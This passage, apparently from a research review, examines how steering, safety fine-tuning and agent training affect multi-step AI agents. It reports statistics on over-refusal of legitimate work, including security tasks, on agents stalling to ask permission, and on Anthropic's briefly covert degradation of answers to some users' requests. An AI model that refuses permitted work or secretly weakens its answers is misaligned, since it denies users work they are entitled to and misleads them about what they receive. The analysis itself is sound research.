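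On Llama-3.1-8B, 5 of 20 random vectors did at least as well as the intended one. On Mistral-7B, the intended vector gained 12 decisions, compared with 19 for the same vector reversed and 29 for the average random vector. These results give no good evidence that the vector's direction mattered in either model.

For the remaining three models, the researchers fixed the vectors, strengths and pass criteria before opening the test data. The chosen vector beat all 59 random vectors on all three, but only Qwen3-8B passed. The estimates for Qwen3-4B and Gemma-2-9B were positive but too uncertain to pass. On Qwen3-8B, steering broke no correct decisions, but it touched only six, so the true breakage rate among touched decisions could still be as high as 39%.

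The audit scored one decision at a time, before any tool ran. It shows how steering could contribute to compounding errors, because steering can raise a model's average score and still introduce new mistakes into steps that would have gone right.

### Steering tool use up and down

Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering*, ran models on short tasks with real tool loops. They had the models begin each turn with a heading such as "Reasoning", "Code" or "Search", and steered only at the marker that opens the heading. This leaves nearly all tokens unsteered and intervenes just as the model chooses its next action. Adding the steering vector discouraged tool use, and removing the activations' component along that vector encouraged it.

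Steering could both reduce and increase tool use. On maths problems, Llama-3.1-8B's average number of tool calls fell from 1.93 to 0.35 when the model was steered down and rose to 2.25 when it was steered up. But across all five models, steering in either direction lowered accuracy on the maths problems and on questions about current facts. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the factual questions fell from 56% to 45% when it was steered toward fewer searches, and to 44% when it was steered toward more.

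After downward steering, the 12-billion-parameter Mistral-Nemo made almost exactly as many searches as before (1.20 per question, compared with 1.19), but its accuracy fell from 59% to 47%. This loss doesn't fit the explanation that the models already used tools about as much as they should and any change made things worse. Either the vector damaged something besides the decision to search, or another difference between the runs was responsible, possibly the prompt. Chen and colleagues describe their baseline as using an earlier benchmark's prompt, while the steered runs needed a new one that required headings. If the baseline did lack those headings, the new prompt may have caused some of the loss, which would also explain why opposite interventions lowered accuracy by nearly the same amount.

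These tasks averaged fewer than five tool calls, and the study didn't compare short tasks with long ones. Its results show losses on complete tasks, but not whether those losses compound as tasks get longer.

Steering might also help an agent handle errors from its tools. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, altered the output of a code executor and tried to steer three models away from trusting wrong results. At a mild strength, Qwen3-30B accepted fewer wrong results, answered more accurately when the results were wrong, and did no worse when they were right. At the strongest setting, all three models lost accuracy even when the tool was working properly. Telling models to verify conflicting results cut their acceptance of wrong ones from 40% to 30%, and accuracy with a working tool stayed at about 100%. These figures are averages over six models,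 so they aren't directly comparable with the steering results, but a steering vector ought to do better than this instruction.

### Adjusting the strength during a task

If constant steering is too blunt, a controller can adjust it during the task. Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* using OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot arm movements. They wanted the arm to move higher or faster while still completing its task. This isn't safety steering, but each attempt can take hundreds of consecutive control steps, and each movement changes the scene for the next.

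The fixed version of steering held ten neurons at a constant activation. The researchers tested it on four suites of simulated tasks from LIBERO, a robotics benchmark. One suite, LIBERO-Long, has longer tasks with several parts. The table shows success rates when the goal was to raise the arm.

| Suite | No steering | Fixed, strength 10 | Fixed, strength 20 | Learned controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
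| Long | 58.0% | 51.0% | 10.0% | 57.0% |
| Goal | 77.5% | 77.0% | 41.0% | 82.0% |
| Object | 72.0% | 73.0% | 33.5% | 77.0% |
| Spatial | 78.0% | 84.0% | 25.0% | 79.5% |

On average, steering at strength 10 did not reduce the success rate, while strength 20 cut it from 71.4% to 27.4%. When the goal was speed, the success rate at strength 20 was 1.8%. In one task, the arm had to put a mug in a microwave, and fixed steering made it lift the mug so high that the mug hit the top of the oven.

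At strength 20, the model kept 17% of its successes on the long tasks and between 32% and 53% on the other suites. Compounding would produce a lower ratio on longer tasks, and this result is the closest these steering experiments come to measuring it. The evidence is weak, however, because the suites differ in more than length and the long tasks were harder to begin with. When steered for speed at strength 10, the model kept 76% of its successes on both the Long and Goal suites.

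The closed-loop version measures the gap $e_t$ between the target and the arm's current height or speed, and recalculates the strength at every step:

$$a_t = K_P e_t + K_I \sum_{i=0}^{t} e_i + K_D (e_t - e_{t-1})$$

The first term responds to the current gap, the second to a gap that persists, and the third to how quickly the gap is changing. The constants $K_P$, $K_I$ and $K_D$ weight these terms. With this controller, the model succeeded on 71% of tasks when steered for height and 72.5% when steered for speed. With a second controller, which learned by trial and error with a reward for finishing the task, the success rates were 73.9% for height and 76.1% for speed.

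These controllers preserved success on LIBERO partly because they barely steered. On the Goal suite, the arm's average speed was 14.0 cm/s both without steering and with the learned controller, against a target of 30 cm/s. Results on a different set of pick-and-place tasks are more convincing. There, the learned controller raised the arm about as much as fixed steering did, and the model succeeded on 47.6% of tasks, compared with 12.5% under fixed steering and 40% without steering. But Babu and colleagues trained this controller separately for each task, so it may have improved the robot's performance directly as well as limiting the damage from steering.

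A robot's height can be measured at every moment. To apply the method to an agent's harmlessness, a developer would need an equally quick and reliable estimate of how harmful the agent's next action is likely to be. Any error in that estimate would directly affect the steering strength.

### Steering only some activations

Conditional steering tries to leave harmless inputs alone. SAKIKO's classifier is one way to do this, and its record on Phi-3.5-mini shows what can go wrong when the trigger also fires on correct decisions. *AlphaSteer* (2025) builds the condition into the vector. It learns a matrix $M$ that produces the push from the activation:

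$$h' = h + a\,M h$$

The method constrains $M$ so that $Mh$ is close to zero for activations from harmless prompts, and trains it to give the refusal direction for malicious ones. In principle, the agent's ordinary steps would then run almost unchanged. But the constraint depends on a sample of harmless activations, and an agent reading stack traces and test logs may produce activations unlike any in that sample. The paper's case study doesn't test this possibility because it compares answers to individual prompts. The paper also lists large reasoning models as an open question.

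Activation capping sets a limit instead of adding a constant amount. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had models play hundreds of characters, from reviewers to ghosts, and compared the activations with those from the models' default behaviour. The difference gave them a direction $v$ that measures how much a model is acting like its usual assistant self. Activations tended to drift away from the assistant end in emotional or philosophical conversations, and models were more likely to give harmful answers when far from it. To prevent this, the researchers applied

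$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

where $\langle h, v\rangle$ is the activation's component along $v$ and $\tau$ is the lowest value allowed. With $\tau = 5$, a component of 3 goes up to 5, and a component of 6 stays as it is.

Capping activations cut harmful responses by nearly 60% in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B on prompts that try to obtain harmful answers by giving the model a new persona. The models' scores did not fall on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence, but all of those tests use single prompts. The researchers also used the same scores to choose which layers to cap and where to set the limit, so the result may look slightly better than it is.

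Capping may disrupt a coding agent only slightly. In simulated coding conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed close to their usual assistant behaviour, so the cap would have had little to correct. It would probably still act fairly often, because Lu and colleagues set the limit near the average for ordinary assistant answers. Single-prompt scores don't measure whether many small corrections affect a forty-step bug fix.

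### Claude Fable 5's hidden safeguards

The researchers in each of these experiments knew when steering was on, but customers of Claude Fable 5 did not know during the brief period when its hidden safeguards were in place. The original system card listed steering vectors among the methods used, but the passage quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) didn't specify which method applied to which request. The targeted requests included building the software for a model's initial training and designing AI chips. Because Anthropic meant to weaken these answers, the episode is not evidence that steering harms agents by accident.

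Anthropic said it worried that Claude would speed up other developers building equally risky systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards", but that it was uncertain how severe this risk was. A statement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) gave another reason for secrecy besides the one described earlier. According to the statement, a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust, and Anthropic wanted to release the model quickly.

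*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes some critics who objected mainly to the concealment and others who objected to the restriction itself. Among the first group, open-model researcher Nathan Lambert called it "appalling" to lose access to a leading model in an underhand way. Among the second group, Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI argued that Anthropic was using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging anyone else who tried, which would widen the imbalance of power. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, feared that the limits would affect the AI side of research on cancer and Alzheimer's disease.

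Anthropic announced the reversal on 10 June 2026, the day after the release. A visible fallback to Claude Opus 4.8 ended the secrecy but did not resolve Howard's objection. The company also warned that with this change users might see more false alarms while it refined the classifiers.

The hidden safeguards would have affected the customers concerned more than the estimate of 0.03% of traffic suggests, because Anthropic expected the effect to be concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, roughly 30% of their requests would have been affected. If they sent ten times the average, the share would still have been about 3%, enough to affect most sixty-step runs if the affected requests were spread evenly.

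Such a customer would have struggled to prove that anything was wrong. The logs would have been little help, because most failed runs end on a step that looks correct, as the previous section described. For an agent that normally completes 68% of its tasks, a developer would need about 360 runs with the safeguard and 360 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 58%. Ordinary customers had no version of the model without the safeguard. They could have noticed that the agent did worse on training infrastructure than on other code, but training infrastructure may simply be harder to work on.

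## Safety fine-tuning and the alignment tax

Researchers who work with open-weight models can compare a model with and without a safety intervention, which customers of Claude Fable 5 cannot do. For safety fine-tuning, they run the same tests before and after the training. Most of these tests score single answers. A few recent ones use tasks with several steps, and some of those show much larger drops in performance than the single-answer tests do.

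### Why safety training affects other abilities

Developers mainly use three methods. In supervised fine-tuning, they collect $N$ requests $x_i$ with the responses $y_i$ they want, and adjust the model's weights $\theta$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log f_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

where $f_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability that the model gives to the response. This makes every token of the response more likely, not only the refusal. If the examples all contain two sentences of thought followed by "I can't help with that", the model also learns to think for two sentences.

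Preference optimization trains the model on pairs of responses to the same request, making the better response more likely relative to the worse one. A penalty limits how far the model can move from its starting point. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

All three methods change weights that the model also uses for ordinary work. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, work out what one small training step costs. Let $g_s$ be the gradient of the safety loss, meaning the direction in which that loss rises fastest, and $g_r$ the gradient of the reasoning loss. Training moves the weights against the gradient. With step size $\eta$, the safety part of the update lowers reasoning performance by approximately

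$$-\eta\,\langle g_s, g_r\rangle$$

Safety training improves reasoning when the reasoning gradient $g_r$ and the safety gradient $g_s$ have a positive inner product, and harms it when the inner product is negative. For example, if a model had only two weights, with $g_r = (1, 0)$ and $g_s = (-1, 2)$, the inner product would be $-1$, so the safety update would harm reasoning.

The SAVeR² method removes the conflicting part of the safety gradient:

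$$\tilde g_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0, \langle g_s, g_r\rangle)}{\|g_r\|^2}\, g_r$$

In the example, $\tilde g_s = (0, 2)$. To a first approximation, the update no longer affects reasoning and keeps four-fifths of its effect on safety. But the method protects only the abilities that $g_r$ represents. The reasoning data covered mathematics, programming and general knowledge, so nothing in it specifically protected an agent's ability to write valid tool calls or recover from a failed command.

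To measure the tax, researchers subtract one score from another. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as

$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\text{pre}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{safe}})$$

where $\Phi$ is the score on a set of general tests, $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ the weights before safety training and $\theta_{\text{safe}}$ the weights after it. A negative tax means that the model improved.

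### Large losses in reasoning models

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured this loss in reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. They trained s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, for five passes over 1,000 safety examples. The two datasets were DirectRefusal, which paired harmful questions with a short, fixed thought and an immediate refusal, and a sample from SafeChain, which contained long reasoning.

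| Test | Before | After DirectRefusal | After SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 (competition mathematics) | 40.0% | 13.3% | 30.0% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 58.6% | 35.4% | 51.5% |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 91.6% | 48.8% | 87.4% |
| Average | 63.4% | 32.5% | 56.3% |
| Harmful answers to harmful questions | 60.4% | 0.8% | 30.8% |

Ten minutes of DirectRefusal training on eight GPUs lowered the model's average score below the 40.8% scored by Qwen-32B-Instruct, the version of the model before reasoning training. SafeChain lowered the average far less, but the model still answered nearly a third of the harmful questions.

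The drop in performance also varied between models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B lost 15 points on GPQA with DirectRefusal and only one with SafeChain. A related DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain responses, so Huang and colleagues guessed that training on examples in a model's own style lowers its scores less. But SafeChain made the 32B model only slightly safer, so the small loss might mean that the training changed the model little.

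*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the guess directly. The researchers had s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of the first model, rewrite the reasoning and answers in three safety datasets in its own words. They kept the original text wherever the rewrite rambled or commented on the instructions. They then trained separate copies of the model on the original and rewritten versions.

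| Safety dataset | Average reasoning score before training | After the original wording | After the model's own wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 57.8% | 18.5% | 48.7% |
| STAR-1 | 57.8% | 40.7% | 44.1% |
| R1-ACT | 57.8% | 21.1% | 42.3% |

The reworded data still made the models safe, with average safety scores of at least 96%. Since the requests were the same, much of the damage must have come from how the responses were written. Rewording may also have changed the reasoning's length, so the experiment doesn't fully separate style from length. But short reasoning can't fully explain the damage, because R1-ACT contains structured reasoning about each request and did nearly as much damage as DirectRefusal.

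Some of the lost points may come from missing or unusable answers rather than worse reasoning. After training on the original R1-ACT, the model scored 4.3% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question. Guessing would get about 10%, so the model must often have failed to give a usable answer. The tests stopped each response at 5,000 tokens, which may have cut some off before the answer. Even before safety training, the model scored only 28.7% on MMLU-Pro, half the score of an ordinary Qwen model that doesn't produce long reasoning. If an agent failed this way, its scaffold would have no action to run.

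### Smaller losses and occasional gains

The trade-off seemed unavoidable to Huang and colleagues, at least when safety training follows reasoning training. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) includes the word "inevitably" in its definition of the tax, but newer results don't support the claim that the trade-off is inevitable.

The SAVeR² experiments compared several methods on three DeepSeek reasoning models, averaging scores over two mathematics tests, two programming tests and a knowledge test. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the five competing methods lowered the average score by 2.0 to 5.6 points, while SAVeR² lowered it by 0.7. On the 14-billion-parameter model, the competitors lowered it by 0.8 to 9.0 points, while SAVeR² raised it by 0.5. SAVeR² also raised the score of the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, by 1.5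 points. It made all three models much safer, using only 1,000 to 3,000 examples for reinforcement learning.

One more correct answer on AIME24, which has 30 problems, would raise the average by more than the 14-billion-parameter model's entire gain. The 7-billion-parameter model's average fell only slightly, but its score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, dropped from 39.8% to 33.7%, which matters more to a coding agent than the average does. The researchers also trained the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 on 15,000 examples, and its score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from 86.6% to 85.3%.

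One of the competing datasets was STAR-1, which Xie and colleagues had also used. It lowered their model's score by 17 points, but the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's by only four. The two studies used different tests and starting models, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that the performance loss from a given safety dataset varies.

Developers may also need to do much less training. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, trained a simple classifier on models' activations to predict whether the models would refuse. In several unsafe reasoning models, the classifier predicted refusal for most of the reasoning, but its refusal score fell sharply in the last few tokens before the answer. Training only on the examples with the sharpest drops gave comparable safety with 1.7% of the data. Xie and colleagues found that ten examples could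 be enough to make a model refuse. If a model already recognises harmful requests, a small change to its weights may be enough to make it refuse them, and should do less damage to its other abilities.

Developers can also include the safety examples in the model's initial training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that this has only a marginal effect on general capabilities. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, concludes that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that improving one must reduce the other. The results on reasoning models are more consistent with this advice than with an unavoidable tradeoff.

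### Before and after on multi-step tasks

None of these scores gives a step error rate for the $p^n$ formula. A competition problem is much harder than listing the files in a repository, but it doesn't require the model to react to an error message or remember an edit from ten steps ago. Tests that let the agent act and then check the result are more informative, but their results conflict sharply.

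*AgentAlign* (2025) introduced a dataset that pairs harmful requests with refusals and harmless requests with worked examples of tool use. It trained three models on this data and tested them on the harmless half of AgentHarm, a set of multi-step tasks that gives partial credit. Ministral-8B's score fell from 69.1% to 63.3%, but scores rose for Qwen2.5-7B (from 53.4% to 64.2%) and for Functionary, a tool-use model based on Llama (from 45.9% to 53.5%). Ministral lost about four points even on tasks it didn't refuse, so over-refusal explains only part of its loss. The share of tasks on which it earned full marks stayed at 35.8%. Training Qwen2.5-7B without the harmless examples lowered its score to about 35%.

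Sun, Liu and Weng (2026), in *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, got a very different result from the same dataset. They trained Qwen3-4B for one pass over all 18,749 examples and tested it on 200 multi-turn tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) and 207 tasks from API-Bank. The BFCL tasks require several actions in sequence and check the final state of a simulated environment, while API-Bank compares the model's tool calls with correct ones. They also varied how many other harmless tasks the agent had completed earlier in the session. The table adds the share of its original success rate that the model kept.

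| Earlier tasks | BFCL before | BFCL after | Share kept | API-Bank before | API-Bank after | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.0% | 17.0% | 27% | 85.6% | 64.8% | 76% |
| 5 | 68.5% | 17.5% | 26% | 85.6% | 63.0% | 74% |
| 10 | 64.5% | 18.5% | 29% | 84.5% | 62.0% | 73% |
| 20 | 65.5% | 14.0% | 21% | 82.4% | 60.2% | 73% |

The loss is severe from the first task and barely grows over the session. The dip to 21% amounts to a handful of tasks. In this experiment, then, a longer history mostly doesn't make the alignment tax worse. But the earlier tasks were separate requests, so a mistake in one didn't leave the next with a broken file to work on. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether the tax grows when one task needs more dependent steps.

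Comparing the two benchmarks weakly suggests that losses may compound over longer tasks. The model kept about three-quarters of its successes on API-Bank and about a quarter on BFCL's multi-turn tasks. Independent losses would produce that gap if one BFCL task were equivalent to about five API-Bank tasks in a row. However, the benchmarks differ in many other ways, including how they score a task.

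Sun, Liu and Weng say the model had learned to refuse or avoid tool calls, but they report only success rates for this experiment, so its failures could also include malformed or badly chosen calls. They attribute the disagreement with *AgentAlign* to AgentHarm's easier tasks. Differences between the models may also have contributed. Qwen2.5-7B had earned full marks on only 16.5% of the AgentHarm tasks before training, so it had plenty to learn from the examples. Qwen3-4B was already a capable tool user, and the training taught it to imitate Mistral-Large, which wrote the dataset's multi-step examples. Xie and colleagues found that this kind of mismatch in style harms reasoning.

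### Damage from ordinary training data

An experiment in *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) separates the effect of safety examples from that of the harmless examples used alongside them. The researchers trained one copy of Qwen3.5-4B on 50,000 harmless examples of tool use. Other copies also received about 30,000 safety examples, in which an agent refuses the unsafe part of a task and tries to finish the rest. For one of these copies, a separate model first filtered out poor examples. The researchers tested the copies on AgentDojo and AgentDyn, two sets of tool-use tasks, without any attack on the agent.

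| Training | AgentHarm, harmless tasks | BFCL | AgentDojo | AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 76.0% | 77.2% | 49.4% |
| Harmless examples | 63.2% | 83.2% | 36.1% | 25.0% |
| Plus unfiltered safety examples | 86.5% | 78.7% | 38.5% | 6.1% |
| Plus filtered safety examples | 83.3% | 81.1% | 42.5% | 6.1% |

On AgentDojo, training on the harmless examples caused the entire drop in score, and adding safety examples raised the score slightly. On AgentDyn, the harmless examples halved the success rate, and adding safety examples then cut the remaining rate by three-quarters. A researcher who compared only the first and last rows would wrongly attribute the whole loss on both benchmarks to safety training.

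The table also supports Sun, Liu and Weng's explanation. The model in the last row did as well as the original on AgentHarm and better on BFCL, but lost nearly nine-tenths of its successes on AgentDyn. The BFCL score here covers a broad mix of function-calling tests, not just the multi-turn tasks. A good BFCL score is therefore weak evidence that an agent can still finish longer tasks. *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) relied partly on BFCL when it reported that its safer agents stayed useful, though those agents also beat the original models on the researchers' own tests of usefulness.

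*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) found one way that harmless training examples can do harm. Its researchers trained small models on simulated tasks in which a tool that matched the topic of the request was always the right one to call. The models then began calling tools that sounded relevant but couldn't do what the user had asked. The safety part of the training, which taught models to ask before acting, didn't cause this; the trained model asked a question in just 5 of the 122 cases that it got wrong only after training. A formatting test wouldn't catch this fault, because the agent's commands would be valid but useless for the task.

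### When a safer agent does less

Some safety training is meant to change what an agent does with legitimate requests. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) used ToolEmu, a set of 144 multi-step tasks with simulated tools. In one, the user asks the agent to free as much disk space as possible, and the agent has to work out that it shouldn't delete important files. Plaut used preference optimization to train four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on half of the tasks, then tested them on the other half. A judge model scored safety and helpfulness separately.

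Across all the versions, safer models were less helpful, and a straight line explained 77% of the variation. Training for both goals at once produced a model that fell on the same line. Yet safety and helpfulness scores were almost uncorrelated in the data from which Plaut built the training examples, and some of those trajectories did well on both. In these, the agent typically looked up the relevant facts and then offered the user clear options. The tasks therefore allowed a good compromise, but training did not produce a model that achieved it.

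An agent can get a lower helpfulness score here without having lost any ability. The score measures how far the agent got with the request, so an agent that stops to ask permission loses points even if it could have finished the job. Stopping to ask would still stall an unattended workflow.

Plaut also trained models for safety first and helpfulness second. These models kept about 84% of the safety gain over models trained only for helpfulness. For example, if helpfulness training alone gave a safety score of 1.0 and safety training alone gave 2.0, a model trained for safety and then helpfulness would score about 1.84.

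### Agent training and harmful requests

Hahm and colleagues found that safety behavior persisted much less than in Plaut's study when they trained models on demonstrations of ordinary web and coding tasks. Llama-3.1-8B's success rate on WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 realistic web tasks, rose from 2.4% to 22.4%. On WebDojo, its refusal rate for harmful tasks fell from 32% to 8%, and its completion rate for them rose from 24% to 62%. The two studies measured different things, since Plaut's tasks were mostly legitimate requests that needed care.

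The other two web agents, GLM-4-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, completed far more harmful tasks after training because they had become better at using websites. Each had refused only 3% of harmful tasks before training, and both refused slightly more afterward. In coding, refusals fell in all five models tested, from 20% to 3% of harmful tasks for Gemini 2.0 Flash but only from 40% to 37% for GPT-4o mini.

The researchers traced the lost refusals to the first few words of a response. Before training, every refusal by Llama on WebDojo began with "I cannot". After training, the model gave much higher probability to words that begin an action. Forcing each response to start with "I can't" raised refusals of harmful web tasks to 100%. But it also cut the success rate from 22.4% to 10.3% on WebArena-Lite and from 84.3% to 46.8% on simulated household tasks that the agent solves by writing code.

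The proposed remedy, Prefix Injection Guard (PING), searches for a better text to open the agent's responses. GPT-4o proposes several short texts, and the agent tries each one on a few harmless and harmful tasks. A text scores well if the agent refuses the harmful tasks but not the harmless ones. The best texts go back to GPT-4o as examples for the next round. The winning text for one web agent is an instruction to support constructive queries and firmly reject those that could lead to damage. In web tasks, the text starts with a "#" so that the software running the agent's commands treats it as a comment and still executes the command.

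PING raised refusals of harmful tasks by an average of 68 percentage points for web agents and 45 for coding agents. With PING, all five coding agents refused more often than before their agent training, though none came close to refusing every harmful task. The Llama coding agent refused 15% of harmful tasks before agent training, 3% after it and 36% with PING. Task success fell by an average of 1.8 points in both areas and by no more than 5 for any agent, and two of the five coding agents did slightly better with PING.

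The web agents succeeded on only about 16% of tasks on average, so a loss of 1.8 points is roughly one success in nine. On 165 tasks, however, that is only about three tasks per agent and could easily be chance. PING's search rewards a text for avoiding needless refusals, not for finishing harmless tasks, so it could select one that makes the agent worse at those tasks. PING adds its text to every response, as constant steering adds its vector at every step, but the household tasks allowed at most five turns, too few to show whether a small loss in performance builds up.

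## Over-refusal in multi-step tasks

Safety training can also make a model refuse harmless requests, which researchers call over-refusal. This is a milder version of what happened to the agent that had to open every response with "I can't". Over-refusal happens even when every training example correctly pairs harmful requests with refusals and harmless ones with helpful answers.

### Why models refuse harmless requests

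*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi et al., 2026) traces over-refusal to the harmless parts of harmful training examples. For example, a request for help with a fake testimonial video contains the words "can you help me" and the innocent activity of making a video. Training pairs the whole request with a refusal, without marking which words justified it. The harmless parts, which the researchers call refusal triggers, can later set off a refusal by themselves.

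To test this, they had GPT-4o rewrite the harmful training requests as harmless ones that kept as much of the original as possible. A request about breaking into a filing cabinet became one about opening it legally. An uncensored version of Llama 3 8B refused 4% of the rewritten requests before safety training and 71% afterwards, although harmless requests with helpful answers had 80% of the weight in training. The refusal rate fell to 45% when GPT-4o dropped more of the original details, so resemblance to the harmful examples matters.

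Resemblance to harmful requests probably doesn't fully explain the refusals. When the harmless training examples were about 22,000 ordinary requests, the trained model also refused 96% of a set of school mathematics problems. A Qwen model refused 30% of them. Training seems to have made both models more likely to refuse in general.

Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, offer a reason. Refusals tend to repeat the same few phrases, so examples of refusing push the model's weights in similar directions and their effects add up. Helpful answers vary much more. For a harmless request $x$, the researchers define the model's preference for refusing as

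$$m = \log p(\text{refusal} \mid x) - \log p(\text{helpful answer} \mid x)$$

One training step on harmful requests, with step size $\eta$ and average gradient $\bar g$, changes this preference by approximately

$$\Delta m \approx \eta\,\langle g_{\text{refuse}} - g_{\text{help}},\ \bar g\rangle$$

Here $g_{\text{refuse}}$ and $g_{\text{help}}$ are the gradients from training the model to refuse $x$ and to answer it, respectively. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, when $x$ was harmless but sounded dangerous, $\bar g$ resembled $g_{\text{refuse}}$ more than $g_{\text{help}}$. Learning to refuse harmful requests would also make the model more likely to refuse $x$, and a correctly labelled example has to counteract this.

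Correct labels alone can account for most of a reduction in over-refusal. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 500 examples, of which 100 were alarming but harmless requests with helpful answers. The model then answered 66% of such requests on a hard test, up from 26%. Their method, which also corrects the gradients, raised this to 77%. On Gemma-7B, though, ordinary fine-tuning lowered the share from 62% to 58%.

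Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, studied requests to perform ordinary tasks on sensitive sentences, such as judging the sentiment of "How to kill a person?" In the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B, the activations for a translation request that the model refused were similar to those for one it answered. The direction in the activations that led to needless refusals overlapped only partly with the direction for correct refusals (a cosine similarity of 0.41 at one layer, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated). The direction for needless refusals also differed between tasks.

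The two groups disagree about whether needless refusals share a common cause inside the model. Chen and colleagues found that harmful requests and harmless ones that sound alarming were easy to tell apart around layer 13 but overlapped more in later layers, and they describe needless refusal as a pull towards one shared set of refusal directions. Maskey and colleagues conclude that each task needs its own correction. Their prompts may explain some of the difference, because a fixed instruction such as "Translate into French" makes prompts for the same task look alike, and all 48 needless refusals came from two tasks. But agents also often apply a routine operation to text that someone else wrote.

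### Tests that use single prompts

Two benchmarks shaped the study of over-refusal. XSTest, published in 2024, combines harmless prompts that sound dangerous with similar prompts that are harmful. A harmless one might ask how to kill a frozen computer process. OR-Bench, published in 2025, has 80,000 automatically generated prompts in ten categories that models often reject. According to Xue and colleagues, it also includes OR-Bench-Hard, a set of prompts that strong models still found difficult, and a set of toxic prompts that prevents a model from doing well by answering everything.

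OR-Bench uses another model to sort each response into a direct answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal, where the tested model offers something other than what the user asked for. Both kinds of refusal count against the tested model on harmless prompts.

Llama-2-7B-Chat, released in 2023, failed to answer nearly three-quarters of the OR-Bench-Hard prompts in Chen and colleagues' tests. Developers' own reports suggest that recent models do much better on harmless prompts. According to Anthropic's system card of September 2026, the model behind Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests about sensitive topics. Anthropic ran these tests on Mythos 5.1, so they measure the model's own refusals rather than false alarms from the public version's extra filters. Anthropic also reported very low over-refusal rates in similar areas for the previous generation.

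On cybersecurity tests in Claude Code, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also over-refused more often.

### How one step can end a task

In the date-function bug fix, the sample exploit in the security test could make the model itself refuse, as well as set off a filter. The agent might also have to kill a hung test process or delete a stored login token, and both can sound alarming. It might hand part of the work to a subagent, a separate model instance with its own instructions. A subagent told only to write an input that crashes the parser lacks the context that the crash is for a regression test.

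A refusal at the start wastes only a few seconds of the user's time, but a refusal at step 35 may waste the previous 34 steps and leave the repository with a half-finished repair.

Whether these refusals compound depends on what causes them. If a model objects to the topic of a task, it will probably refuse at the start, and longer tasks won't be refused more often. If it objects to individual steps, and each of $k$ alarming steps has an independent chance $q$ of ending the run, the chance of finishing without a refusal is $(1-q)^k$. A 200-step task with one alarming step would then be less likely to end in a refusal than a 20-step task with five.

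Security work contains many such steps. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,390 legitimate single prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, all models from 2024, refused 12.2% of them, a figure that includes answers too generic to act on.

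| Task | Share of prompts refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (making a system harder to attack) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

The researchers argue that refusals would disrupt an autonomous agent more than they did the students, because a student can rephrase a request or do the work by hand. At the rates in the table, an agent that had to analyse malware and then harden the system would get past both steps only 37% of the time if refusals were independent. But this figure is calculated from single prompts, and refusals within one incident would probably be related. Newer models may also behave differently.

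Removing trigger words from an agent's input might not help much. The models refused 30.5% of prompts containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest. But a classifier that used only whether a prompt contained such words or claimed authorisation scored just 0.57 at predicting refusals, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. One that used a numerical representation of each prompt's meaning scored 0.83. This fits Xue and colleagues' finding that closeness to harmful training examples matters.

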